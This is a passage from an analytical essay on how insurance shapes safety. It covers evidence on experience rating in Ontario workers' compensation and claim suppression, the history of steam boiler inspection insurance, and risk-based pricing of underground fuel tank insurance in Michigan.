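Firms with higher factors had fewer claims involving time off, but about as many claims in total. Much of the apparent improvement seems to be a shift from claims with time off to claims without it. The rise in permanent impairments without time off is particularly hard to explain as better safety, since these workers had lasting damage but, according to the records, never missed a day because of it.

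The figures for benefit days support the same conclusion. If claims with time off are 1.4% lower and days on benefits are 3.7% lower, the average claim must involve about 2.3% fewer days. More than half of the reduction in days therefore comes from shorter absences, and the rest from fewer absences.

Shorter absences can be good for workers, as when an employer adapts a job so that someone with an injured back can do it sitting down. But an employer may also pressure the same person to come in and do nothing useful. Emile Tompa, who led the research, said researchers could not tell from the study which was happening, according to the Institute for Work & Health. The institute also reported that firms with higher factors had more claims that reopened after three years, when further costs no longer counted in their experience rating. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Is experience rating hurting prevention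 efforts?*, Tompa said the program seemed to affect what employers did after an injury more than whether the injury happened.

Another study from the institute suggests that time off depends on more than how badly someone is hurt. Peter Smith and his team matched 7,000 Ontario claims without time off to claims for similar injuries with time off. According to OHS Canada's *Line between no-time-loss injuries and time-loss injuries becoming blurrier*, they found that the employer's premium rate and how physical the job is may be linked to whether a claim involves time off.

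In 2004 the board raised the range of rating factors from 25%–90% to 40%–100%. Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013) used this change to study the same 21,558 firms in *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, published in the *Journal of Occupational and Environmental Medicine*. All seven of their measures fell afterwards, including total claims, permanent impairments and sudden injuries. However, the falls continued existing trends, and the board had raised the factors for every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

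This later result is more favourable to experience rating than the earlier one, since a shift between categories cannot reduce all of them at once. But the existing trends could explain the result, and Tompa and colleagues still thought firms might be concentrating on managing claims and their costs.

The timing of the premium change also seems to matter. *A Comparative Analysis of the Financial Incentives of Two Distinct Experience-Rating Programs* (2016) compares Ontario with British Columbia, where the board adjusts premiums in advance from past records, much as American bureaus do. Tompa's team followed 13,000 organizations in Ontario and 6,600 in British Columbia over five years. Past premium changes affected later claims in both provinces, but the effects were larger and faster in Ontario and lasted longer in British Columbia. Tompa told the Institute for Work & Health that both programs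 were "effective incentives for reducing various types of claims outcomes". Those outcomes are claims, and the comparison does not settle how many injuries either program prevented.

### How reviewers graded the evidence

Researchers at the same Toronto institute have twice reviewed the whole field. They graded the evidence by the number of studies, their quality and how well they agreed. *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007), for which Tompa was the corresponding author, compared experience rating with government enforcement:

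| Measure | Grade of evidence that it reduces injuries |
|---|---|
| A higher degree of experience rating | Moderate |
| Safety inspections | Limited to mixed |
| The general threat of citations and penalties | Limited to mixed |
| Citations and penalties that a firm actually receives | Strong |

Firms seem to take more care after being fined, but there is less evidence that the prospect of a fine makes other firms careful. The evidence for experience rating falls between the two. The grades show how sure the reviewers were, not how large the effects are, so the table does not mean that fines prevent more injuries than experience rating. Experience rating may reach far more employers than fines do, so even a modest effect on each could prevent more injuries overall.

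*Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, 2012) left the grade at moderate. It found six usable studies on introducing experience rating, which linked its introduction to fewer injuries. Another seven, on strengthening it, linked a higher degree of experience rating to fewer and less severe injuries. The newer studies were better than the older ones, but there were few of them, perhaps because compensation boards do not readily share their data.

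These grades carry over the weaknesses of the original studies. *A critical review of literature on experience rating in workers' compensation systems* (Mansfield, MacEachen and colleagues, 2012) judges much of the same literature far more harshly. It criticizes many statistical studies for drawing large conclusions from indirect measures and simple assumptions about behavior, and some for combining places with quite different rules. It also finds that few researchers had gone into workplaces to ask how experience rating affects people there. Tompa co-wrote this review too, so the disagreement has more to do with how far claims data can be trusted than with rival groups of researchers.

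In a broader survey, *The Economics of Occupational Safety and Health*, Ruser and Butler (2009) found wide agreement among economists that firms and workers respond to financial incentives. They added that these incentives sometimes improve safety and sometimes harm it.

### Hidden claims and temporary workers

Groups representing injured workers in Ontario argue that experience rating mainly does harm. Injured Workers Online's *Experience Rating* (2015) describes evidence that employers discourage accident reports and control claims, and says that experience rating takes money away from safety. It also says that Ontario's labour ministry uses claims figures to help decide where to send inspectors, so an employer that hides injuries may avoid inspections as well as surcharges. None of the statistical studies measure this effect. If employers often avoid inspections this way, experience rating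 weakens the government's safety work while appearing to improve safety.

Official reviews have taken the problem seriously but have not measured it. According to Injured Workers Online, the law professor Harry Arthurs called experience rating a "moral crisis" in his 2012 review of the board's funding and urged the province to change it radically or end it. A 2013 report for the board by the consultancy Prism found that claim suppression was real but that nobody could quantify it. The board nevertheless expanded experience rating in a new system that took effect in 2020.

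Temporary work gives employers another way to improve their records. If a factory hires an agency worker for its most dangerous machine, the agency is the employer, and an injury goes on the agency's record. The factory's claims fall even if the machine injures as many people as before. The factory would then look safer in a study that measures claims firm by firm. The advocates say experience rating has helped the agency industry grow in this way. In March 2018, Ontario's labour minister announced a change to the penalties for employers, which Injured Workers Online presented as help for temporary workers. The advocates welcomed the change but thought much remained to do.

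Joel Schwartz, a lawyer at a legal clinic for accident victims, compared the board's rebate records with court convictions. According to Injured Workers Online, he found that 135 employers convicted of safety offences between 2011 and 2013 received premium rebates in the same period, and that many of the rebates were larger than the fines. This is embarrassing for a program meant to reward safety, because it shows that an employer can have a good claims record without having a safe workplace. It does not show that convicted employers receive rebates more often than others do, because that would require knowing how many employers of each kind received none.

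Defenders of experience rating argue that employers will do more to avoid a large cost than a small fine. The economists Kniesner and Leeth (1991), writing in a Cato Institute magazine, wanted the American safety agency OSHA to do research instead of setting and enforcing standards, with fuller experience rating taking over some of its role. In a later piece, they put safety fines at $132 million a year, against $210 billion in extra wages that employers pay for dangerous work. The second figure covers wages, not premiums, but the argument is similar.

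Employers also see experience rating as fairer, because careful firms stop subsidizing careless ones. An employer who disputes a claim is not necessarily trying to avoid paying an honest one. Employers' appeals are only one of several reasons the number of denied claims rises.

The fairness argument is reasonable, but it does not depend on whether experience rating makes anyone safer. The argument about the size of the incentive has a bigger gap, because when each claim costs an employer more, the employer has more reason to prevent claims but also more reason to hide them. A government inspector can at least look at an unguarded machine, whoever employs the person using it. The best reply to the critics is the California finding that average claim costs did not change, but none of the studies above repeated that test in Ontario's program.

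### Injuries that are hard to hide

If experience rating mainly makes workplaces safer, it should reduce serious injuries as well as minor ones, but the effect should be smaller for injuries that are harder to hide if it mainly reduces reporting.

The evidence leans slightly towards the second pattern. Ruser's results were weaker for lost-workday injuries than for all injuries, and in the Ontario study of rating factors, claims with time off fell while permanent impairments did not. The California results are evidence against this pattern, since claims with time off fell by more than total claims. An employer can turn a claim with time off into a medical claim by finding the worker something to do the next morning, but this would not change the total number of claims, which also fell in California. For both to fall without better safety, employers would have to relabel some injuries and conceal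 others.

Experience rating could also have a weaker effect on serious injuries without any concealment. The American mod formula largely discounts the excess part of a claim, so an honest employer following its financial incentives would work hardest to prevent common small injuries. A larger fall in small injuries is therefore equally consistent with concealment and with real prevention.

Deaths are too rare for most studies to use, though in principle they could show whether experience rating makes work safer. According to Econlib, the American workplace death rate has been below 4 per 100,000 workers since 1997. If each of the 5,309 newly rated California employers had ten workers, together they would have about two deaths a year, and no statistical method could detect a 17% change in that. Moore and Viscusi had national data on deaths, but they studied the level of benefits and did not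 isolate the effect of experience rating.

Researchers in other kinds of insurance have tried to measure the two responses separately. *Experience Rating and Moral Hazard in Insurance Markets* (Li and Zheng, 2024) uses a 5% sample of car insurance policies in China, where a reform that raised the penalties for claiming took effect at different times in different places, to estimate risky driving separately from drivers' decisions about whether to claim. A staggered reform would have helped in Ontario in 2004, because firms still under the old factors would have shown how much claims were falling without the change.

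### What employers spend on safety

The main studies above infer safer workplaces from claims or deaths, and none measures how much employers spend on guards, training or ventilation. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon are among the few who have studied employers' practices directly, in a 2002 article on what determines firms' safety efforts and claims management. Without more such work, both the claim that experience rating increases safety spending and the critics' claim that it diverts money elsewhere remain mostly inferences.

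The critics could be right because managing claims can make safety less profitable. Otherwise, a firm that can save money on both should buy both. Suppose each injury adds $10,000 to a firm's later premiums, and a machine guard that costs $8,000 would prevent one injury. The guard saves the firm $2,000. If the firm then hires a consultant who disputes claims and hurries people back to work, the premium increase might fall to $6,000 per injury. The guard would now lose the firm $2,000, and the firm won't buy it unless it has other reasons to protect its workers.

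## Inspection: the case of steam boiler insurance

Experience rating depends on past accidents, but a steam boiler about to burst may never have had one. Britain had about 50 recorded boiler explosions a year in the 1860s, among 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, based on figures in Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. At that rate, a mill with two typical boilers would have had an explosion once every 1,000 to 2,000 years on average. An insurer that relied on past losses would have charged the owner of a badly corroded boiler no more than anybody else. But an engineer who climbed inside with a hammer could often find the corrosion in one visit. Boiler insurers therefore hired engineers, and by about 1916 those in the United States were spending roughly half of their premiums on inspection.

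### What inspectors looked for

A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. The pressure rarely exceeded 10 pounds per square inch in the eighteenth century, but early in the nineteenth, engineers began to use more than 30. This saved fuel but made explosions much more likely. The water in a working boiler is hotter than its normal boiling point, so if a plate tears and the pressure drops, part of the water turns to steam and rips the boiler further open. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) compares each cubic foot of water at 60 pounds of pressure to a pound of gunpowder.

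Marten was chief engineer of an English boiler insurer and had a commercial interest in showing that inspection worked. He traced 219 British explosions over four years to these causes:

| Cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Faulty construction or repair | 95 |
| Faults that only a periodic examination would reveal | 62 |
| Faults that a careful attendant should have prevented | 54 |
| Outside or uncertain causes | 8 |

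He believed regular examination would have detected nearly all of these faults. His own classification supports a more modest claim, since an inspector was the only safeguard in 62 cases, or 28%.

Corrosion worried Marten most. It thinned the iron where nobody looked, such as under the brickwork or insulation around a boiler. Owners of one group of boilers covered them with ashes, and the tops became dangerously thin in less than two years. At Aberaman in Wales, water from iron mines corroded two boilers for about eight years before they exploded together in 1864. People there had seen the corrosion but thought it harmless, so the inspector's judgment mattered as much as access to the boiler.

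Many public authorities relied on the hydraulic test, in which a tester fills the boiler with water and raises the pressure above its working level. According to Marten, old boilers had passed this test at double their working pressure despite dangerous corrosion. He recommended examining every part often, inside and out. The owner had to shut the boiler down for this, and the brick flues had to be wide enough for a man to crawl through.

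Inspectors could not control how a boiler was used after they left. It was not unusual for attendants to put bricks on a safety valve to raise the pressure, and one factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four floors of workers. Shavell's distinction between equipment that an insurer can check and behavior that it cannot fits this case closely. British trade unions thought misuse was the main cause of explosions and wanted the government to certify boiler attendants. They claimed that insurers opposed certification because it would reduce policy sales.

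### The Manchester association

A disastrous explosion in 1854 led to a public meeting, and in January 1855 a group of steam users in Manchester set up what became known as the Manchester Steam Users' Association to inspect their boilers. The engineer William Fairbairn, who had been calling for inspection since 1851, led the effort. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. They received a written report after each inspection, but the inspectors could only advise. Fairbairn also wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

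The association paid nothing if a boiler it had inspected burst. Its committee opposed boiler insurance because it expected insured owners to become careless, an early statement of the moral hazard argument. But many owners wanted insurance, and Bartrip reports that only a fraction of Manchester's boiler users joined. In 1859, the Steam Boiler Assurance Company opened in Manchester and sold inspection and insurance together. The association lost business to such insurers, and in 1864 it agreed to accept financial liability for explosions of boilers it had inspected.

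Combining inspection with insurance gives the inspector's employer more reason to insist on thorough work, because it pays for what the inspector misses. Logue quotes the economist Victor Goldberg, who said that the combination in effect makes the inspector's pay depend on success. The strength of this incentive depends on the size of the policy. Some British owners insured for a nominal amount, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, and with so little at stake the insurer sometimes didn't inspect at all.

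### The Hartford company's inspections

The idea reached the United States through a discussion club of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut. According to the company history published by the insurer HSB, the club's members reasoned that insurance would encourage owners to have their boilers inspected and would guarantee the quality of the inspection. The firm opened in 1866 as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company and had no American competitor until 1883.

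By early 1869 the company had 2,500 boilers under its care. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed the company's report for February of that year. Inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. They condemned four boilers as beyond repair, and the owners were replacing them. One inspector tapped a corroded plate with his hammer and broke through it. Another 22 boilers had overloaded safety valves.

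An owner whose boiler got a bad report had to make repairs to get insurance. The company said it had never accepted a boiler until the boiler was in good repair. This is the clearest evidence that inspection did more than help the insurer choose customers, since an owner who replaced a condemned boiler removed a danger.

The company's later figures are much larger. *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper by the insurance writer Fitch from around the company's fiftieth anniversary, reports 1,685,920 defects found between 1906 and 1915, of which 184,240, or 11%, were dangerous. A selection from 1915 shows how much the danger varied with the kind of defect.

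| Defect found in 1915 | Cases | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale stuck to the plates | 42,673 | 1,557 | 4% |
| Internal corrosion | 17,843 | 867 | 5% |
| Defective tubes or flues | 15,156 | 6,683 | 44% |
| Defective pressure gauges | 7,958 | 1,050 | 13% |
| Overloaded safety valves | 1,489 | 453 | 30% |
| No pressure gauge | 40 | 40 | 100% |

These figures do not measure how many explosions inspection prevented. The inspectors decided what counted as dangerous, and a company selling inspection had a reason to report a high number. At the British explosion rate of the 1860s, 184,240 boilers would have had roughly 50 to 90 explosions in a year. Boilers with dangerous defects must have been riskier than that, but how much riskier is unknown because nobody left them unrepaired to measure the difference.

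### Who paid for the inspections

The Hartford company at first charged an annual premium of 1% to 1.5% of the amount insured, with a minimum of $30. In Fitch's example, a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40. By Fitch's time, inspection took about half of all premium income. He gives no figure for claims, but they must have taken less than half for the business to break even, because agents' commissions and office costs also came out of premiums.

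Fitch's preferred formula for the basic premium separates the cost of inspection from the cost of insurance:

Premium = ($25 × N + L) + ($2 × M + $0.10 × N × M)

N is the number of boilers, M is the cover in thousands of dollars, and L is an adjustment for the district, since inspectors had to travel further in thinly populated areas. The first bracket pays for inspection and overheads, and the second for losses. With L set at zero, the formula gives these premiums for two boilers:

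| | $4,000 of cover | $100,000 of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and overheads | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Losses | $8.80 | $220.00 |
| Total premium | $58.80 | $270.00 |
| Share for inspection and overheads | 85% | 19% |

On the smaller policy, lower claims could hardly have justified the inspection. An inspection that cost the insurer $30, for example, would have paid for itself only if losses would have been more than four times as high without it. The owner was mainly buying an engineer's visit, along with some insurance. The insurer also easily recovered the cost of prevention, because the owner paid for each year's inspection in that year's premium.

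The formula does not include the boiler's condition. Fitch knew that risk varied with the type of boiler and the business using it, but the owners of two boilers of the same kind would pay the same basic premium even if one boiler was spotless and the other had barely passed inspection. An owner's financial reason to maintain a boiler was therefore the threat of losing cover, which largely disappeared once the boiler was good enough to pass.

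### From company specifications to state law

HSB's history says that "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers. It gives no examples, and the company benefits from the story. The claim is plausible, though, because factory owners who wanted insurance would avoid boilers that the insurer was likely to reject, which gave boilermakers a reason to follow its specifications. Owners who did not want insurance could ignore them.

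Public rules applied to those owners too. In 1905, a boiler explosion and fire in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and injured 117. Massachusetts introduced statewide rules for boiler construction in 1907, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a model boiler code that states could write into law. By then insurers had collected inspection records for half a century, and they probably influenced the engineers who wrote the code. HSB's history does not show how much of the code came from the company's specifications and how much came from boilermakers and engineers who had studied the same explosions.

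Early public inspection was often poor. In its 1869 report, the Hartford company said it had found many badly corroded boilers in places with annual inspection laws, because those laws required only the hydraulic test. The company was criticizing a competitor, but Marten's evidence about the test supports the criticism. In the New York case *Egan v. Dry Dock*, a boiler exploded and killed the engineer after the city had tested it at 135 pounds in April 1893 and certified it for 90. The explosion shows that a certificate did not guarantee safety, though a single case cannot show that public inspection was worse than private inspection.

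American states eventually combined public rules with private inspectors. Most now accept an insurer's inspection in place of their own, according to the trade site Boiler Connection's *How Boiler Insurance and Inspections Work Together*. The insurers' inspectors hold commissions from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. In North Carolina, the Hartford company does the legally required inspections of insured state-owned boilers, according to the NC Office of State Fire Marshal. The state still issues the operating certificates, and since August 2025 it has billed outside inspection agencies for them.

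This arrangement gives insurers' inspections a legal force they lacked in the nineteenth century. An owner who wants to operate a boiler legally can no longer avoid inspection by going without insurance. The public also benefits from insurers' engineers without relying on insurers to decide which boilers need inspecting.

### Did insurers make boilers safer?

Boiler explosions in Britain became more common for at least 15 years after the Manchester association began work. The table uses figures from Bartrip, who took those for the first three periods from a parliamentary committee and those for the last from a history of a boiler insurer.

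| Period | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840s | 10 | 21 | 2.0 |
| 1850s | 25 | 49 | 2.0 |
| 1860s | 48 | 71 | 1.5 |
| 1878–1885 | 41 | 41 | 1.0 |

The number of boilers was growing and records were improving, so the early rise in deaths does not mean that inspection failed. But between about 1840 and 1869, deaths rose faster than the horsepower of Britain's stationary engines, so growth in steam power does not fully explain the rise. Deaths later fell while the use of boilers grew quickly, and in that sense the improvement was real. The sources do not agree exactly on the numbers. The Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association* puts deaths at 617 between 1864 and 1874, a lower yearly rate than the committee's figure for the 1860s.

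Inspection is only one possible reason for the fall. Boilermakers began replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel from 1865, and in the 1870s they adopted drilled holes and machine riveting. Bartrip also suggests better medical care, more careful managers and workers, and the Employers' Liability Act of 1880. The last column of the table is another reason for caution, because most of the drop in deaths came from explosions becoming less deadly, whereas inspection should mainly make them rarer. Deaths fell by about 42% between the 1860s and 1878–1885, but explosions by only about 16%. Better reporting of small explosions could distort this comparison, particularly after an 1882 law required owners to report explosions to the government.

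Inspection also reached too few boilers to have had a large national effect before 1870. Henry Hiller, the chief engineer of one insurer, estimated that independent bodies inspected fewer than 20,000 boilers that year, less than 20% of the total. If those boilers would otherwise have been as dangerous as the rest, even perfect inspection would have prevented no more than about a fifth of the country's explosions. Inspection could explain much of the later fall in explosions only if it spread to many more boilers.

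None of these sources gives explosion rates for both insured and uninsured boilers, and comparing them would be the obvious test of inspection. Bartrip says the inspecting bodies had good safety records. The Hartford company reported slight damage to only one of its 2,500 boilers in February 1869. But at the British rate, that many boilers would have had only about one explosion a year, so a month without one was to be expected with or without inspection.

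A lower explosion rate among insured boilers would not prove that inspection prevented explosions. A witness told the parliamentary committee that the firms that paid for inspection were those that already looked after their boilers. Insurers also rejected boilers in bad condition. If an insurer examines 1,000 boilers and rejects the 50 worst, but their owners keep running them without insurance, the insurer's record improves while the number of explosions stays the same. Inspection saves lives only when the owner repairs or replaces the boiler, or stops using it.

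American figures are no more conclusive. HSB says there was almost one explosion every four days in the 1850s, or about 90 a year. The company's own records for 1880, reported in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, show 170 explosions, 259 deaths and 555 injuries. Explosions had nearly doubled even though the company had been inspecting boilers for 14 years. But the country also had more boilers, and without knowing how many, nobody can tell whether the risk per boiler rose or fell. There were no consistent national figures until the National Board standardized its incident reporting in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* (2002).

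Railway locomotives offer a rough comparison, because most of their boilers were uninsured. Fitch says they had far more than their share of accidents until a federal agency took control of their design, construction and inspection. The number of explosions then fell noticeably. He had only a year or two of figures, but they suggest that legally required inspection can work without insurance.

Moral hazard was probably small in the early years. Policies covered only about $5,000 per boiler on average until shortly before Fitch wrote, and some explosions cost the owner more than the policy paid. Insurance also did little to weaken owners' legal incentive to protect workers, which was already weak because injured workers in Britain rarely won damages. A boilermaker told the committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". Even an insurer that paid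 only for property saved money by preventing explosions, which also protected workers. The net regulatory effect was therefore very likely positive for boilers that owners repaired after an inspection. It may have become less favorable later, when a single policy could cover several hundred thousand dollars.

The effect on the whole country is harder to judge, because the private inspectors also opposed public inspection. When members of Parliament proposed a government inspection system in 1869, directors of one boiler insurer went to London to lobby against it, and the bill failed without a debate. The chairman of the committee that later rejected compulsory inspection also sat on the Manchester association's committee. Bartrip concludes that the association's work almost certainly delayed government intervention. If public inspectors would have done a reasonable job on the other 80% of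 boilers, that delay could have led to more deaths than private inspection prevented. If public inspectors had relied on the hydraulic test, as many American authorities did, the delay would have done less harm.

### When an inspector misses a defect

Insurers can be liable for careless inspections if somebody relied on the result. Logue's research assistants found 171 reported cases against insurers over their inspections. Of these, 107 involved workers' compensation and 33 involved property insurance, often for boilers and machinery. In the typical boiler case, someone injured by an explosion sues the insurer that inspected the boiler. Logue finds that insurers lose as many of these cases as they win.

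Insurers usually argue that they inspected only to decide whether to offer cover, so nobody should have relied on the result. This argument is weak for boiler insurers because they advertise their engineers' expertise. Many policies also state that an inspection does not guarantee safety, but courts disagree about whether that protects the insurer. In *Van Winkle v. American Steam Boiler Co* (New Jersey Supreme Court, 1890), a mill owner sued the insurer that had inspected a boiler at the paper mill next door. Logue lists the case among those in which courts refused to apply such a disclaimer to third parties.

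This liability could discourage inspection, a concern Logue heard from insurers, but it can also improve inspections. In a case that reached the Seventh Circuit (1912), a federal appeals court, a boiler explosion had caused $97,500 of damage, and the policy's limit was $50,000. The jury ordered the Hartford company to pay the full amount plus interest, and the company appealed, while accepting that it owed the $50,000. Preventing such an explosion saves an insurer $50,000 if it is liable only under the policy, and nearly twice as much if it is also liable for careless inspection.

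The risk of lawsuits is more likely to deter an insurer from inspecting when inspection is an optional extra. A boiler insurer can't easily stop inspecting, because inspection is a large part of what its customers pay for. Liability therefore probably improves boiler inspections more than it reduces their number, though Logue's case counts can't be used to test this.

### Keeping the customer

An insurer also loses money if its inspectors are so strict that customers leave. Owners disliked shutting down a boiler for a full examination because doing so stopped production. Hiller told the parliamentary committee in 1870 that when a customer refused, his company had to cancel the policy or settle for an external examination. The Hartford company reported that its inspectors made 261 external examinations and only 84 internal ones in February 1869. It warned in the same report that serious corrosion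 could be visible only from the inside.

Insurers had little power over an owner who would not cooperate. Charles Thompson, the chairman of Hiller's company, said the company could only refuse to renew the insurance. He knew of defective boilers that had stayed in use after his company rejected them, sometimes with disastrous results. An external inspection may therefore have been safer than cancelling the policy. It let the owner go on calling the boiler inspected, but an inspector who returned the next year might still find a leak or an overloaded valve.

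This testimony describes incomplete inspections and does not show that inspectors changed their reports to please customers. The temptation to do so presumably grew with competition. Before 1883, an American owner who disliked the Hartford company's findings had no other specialist insurer to turn to, but by about 1916, 13 companies sold boiler insurance. An insurer that ignored a dangerous defect still risked a claim, which was a stronger deterrent on a $100,000 policy than on a £100 one. Where a state accepts the insurer's report in place of its own inspection, the public relies on that deterrent and on inspectors who have a professional commission to protect but work for a company that wants to keep its customers.

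## Coverage conditions, feature-based prices and refusals

Boiler insurers influenced owners mainly by threatening to withdraw cover. Insurers can also encourage safety in other ways. An insurer can require a certain precaution before issuing a policy, or it can insure firms without requiring it upfront but refuse to pay a claim if the precaution was missing. It can use feature rating, which bases the premium on equipment and practices that an inspector can check, such as the age of a fuel tank. It can also refuse to insure a firm. Some of these tools prevent accidents, while others mainly determine who pays for them.

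### Four tools on the same plant

The hypothetical plant from the earlier example has a 2% chance each year of doing $50 million of damage to its neighbors. A safety measure costing $200,000 a year would cut that chance to 1%. The owner has $10 million and is required by law to carry $50 million of insurance.

| What the insurer does | Yearly gain to the owner from the measure | Who bears the $50 million if the owner skips it |
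|---|---|---|
| Charges a flat premium with no conditions | $0 | Insurer |
| Refuses to pay if the measure was missing | $200,000 | Owner $10 million, neighbors $40 million |
| Charges $500,000 less for the measure | $500,000 | Insurer |
| Refuses to issue a policy without the measure, as do all other insurers | The plant's whole profit | Nobody, because the plant cannot legally run |

If the insurer pays only when the measure is in place, an owner who skips it has a 2% chance each year of losing $10 million. The average loss is $200,000 a year, exactly what the measure costs. The incentive is twice what it was without insurance, because installing the measure now protects the owner from the whole loss instead of halving the risk. But if the insurer would discover only half of the violations, the incentive drops to $100,000 and the owner has no financial reason to comply. The neighbors would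 then be worse off than under a policy with no conditions, since they could collect only $10 million whenever the insurer refused to pay.

An exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from coverage, can have the same result. According to Ben-Shahar and Logue, environmental policies generally exclude gradual pollution because the policyholder is more likely to know about it in advance. The exclusion protects the insurer from moral hazard. It also gives a firm that can pay for all the damage a full incentive to prevent it, but a judgment-proof firm can lose only its own assets, and its neighbors bear the remaining loss.

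Refusing to issue a policy is the strongest tool in the table, but only where the law requires cover and no other insurer will sell it. If the law doesn't require cover, an owner can keep operating uninsured, as the owners of some rejected boilers did. If another insurer accepts the plant at a higher price, the refusal in effect only raises the owner's premium.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Gas stations store fuel in underground tanks, and before 1990 nearly all of these were bare steel, which corrodes. A leak can spread into groundwater and contaminate drinking water. The cleanup can cost more than a small station will ever earn, so many owners are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay what they would owe. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue that fines after a leak therefore do too little to prevent leaks.

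Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover per leak, from either a private insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds. Owners typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever its age or construction, and a fuel tax covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its own to new claims, and owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

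Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used this difference to test whether private insurance reduces leaks. Owners did not choose between the two systems based on how risky their tanks were, because the subsidized fund was the better deal for everyone wherever it existed. This avoids a problem with the boiler evidence, where careful owners were more likely to pay for inspection.

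The state funds were supposed to pay only owners who complied with federal technical standards. Officials told the researchers that enforcement was poor. William Foskett of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained that administrators saw "assured financing for cleanups" as more important than punishing owners who broke the rules. Refusing to pay would have left gasoline in the ground, so a fund's threat to refuse was not very believable.

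Private insurers charged according to the tank. The table shows yearly premiums per tank from one large insurer, Zurich, in 2004.

| Age of tank | Single-walled | Double-walled |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years | $284–$339 | $185–$221 |
| 11–15 years | $500–$700 | $320–$356 |
| 21–25 years | $1,100–$1,380 | $441–$509 |
| Over 35 years | $1,850 | $620 |

At these prices, the owner of three 25-year-old single-walled tanks would save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them now instead of next year. Yin and colleagues estimate that doing the work a year early costs about $2,700, mainly in interest. Under a state fund, the owner would spend the same $2,700 and save nothing in premiums. Better tanks also lowered premiums. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a basic one but saved over $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, with future savings discounted at 5% a year.

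Zurich also used experience rating, but a past leak raised the premium by only 10% to 20%, while the tank's age and construction could change it tenfold. For the owner of those three old tanks, the increase for a past leak is at most about $830 a year, compared with an average cleanup cost of $125,000.

Insurers also refused to cover some tanks. When Yin and colleagues compared three insurers' 1997 prices for a bare steel system from 1975, one declined to cover it. The other two charged $3,800 and $5,610 a year, more than four times what they charged for a new fiberglass system. Insurers often rejected tanks that fell short of federal corrosion standards, although owners of old tanks legally had until December 1998 to meet them. This may be why the number of active sites dropped abruptly in 1999 in Illinois but not in Michigan, where most substandard sites had already closed or upgraded.

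### Did private insurance prevent the leaks?

Leaks became rarer in all three states as owners removed old tanks, but the fall was largest in Michigan.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–1994 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Yin and colleagues calculate that Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. With about 26,000 sites, that means about 3,200 leaks and $400 million in cleanup costs avoided over eight years. The estimate assumes that without the change, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. If it would instead have fallen by the same percentage, private insurance prevented only about 2,000 leaks.

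The bigger weakness is that only one state changed its system. The reported margins of error allow for mistakes in recording leaks, but not for anything else that may have happened in Michigan at the time. Michigan also started with older tanks, so the 1998 deadline might have produced a larger fall there anyway. Yin and colleagues say the finding needs repeating, and they list nine other states that closed their funds between 1996 and 2007.

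Owners' decisions about their tanks make the insurance explanation more convincing. Among sites that stayed open throughout, the average number of tanks in use fell by 16% in Michigan and hardly changed in Illinois. The number of tanks over 20 years old stayed level in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois. One would expect this response when premiums rise with a tank's age. The sites that stayed open account for about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois.

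The other half came from sites that closed. Michigan did not close a larger share of its sites than Illinois, but the ones it closed were leakier. They had been leakier before 1995 as well, so insurance cannot have caused that difference, though it may have made the worst sites close sooner.

Owners could also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, as some employers hide injuries, but leaks are harder to hide. Inspectors visited 30% to 40% of sites a year in both Michigan and Illinois, and owners had to have the ground checked whenever they removed a tank. Buyers usually test the soil before purchasing a station. An owner who failed to report a suspected leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day and could lose coverage. Yin and colleagues found no evidence that hiding leaks was more common under private insurance, though they had no direct measure of it.

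Every owner in the study had some kind of insurance before and after the change. Like most studies of experience rating, the study therefore shows that better pricing restores care lost to moral hazard, but not how careful insured owners are compared with uninsured ones.

### Bonds for Texas oil producers

Evidence from Texas comes closer to that comparison. When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it to protect groundwater. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost at $20,000 to $180,000 a well. If the owner goes bankrupt before doing so, the well becomes an "orphan" and the state may have to pay to plug it.

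In 1991, Texas began requiring some oil and gas producers to guarantee the environmental costs they might leave behind, and a 2001 law extended the requirement to all producers. A producer could deposit its own money or buy a surety bond, which is an insurer's promise to pay the state if the producer goes out of business without covering those costs. Producers with poor safety records or weak finances pay more for a bond. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) studies the effects of the 2001 extension.

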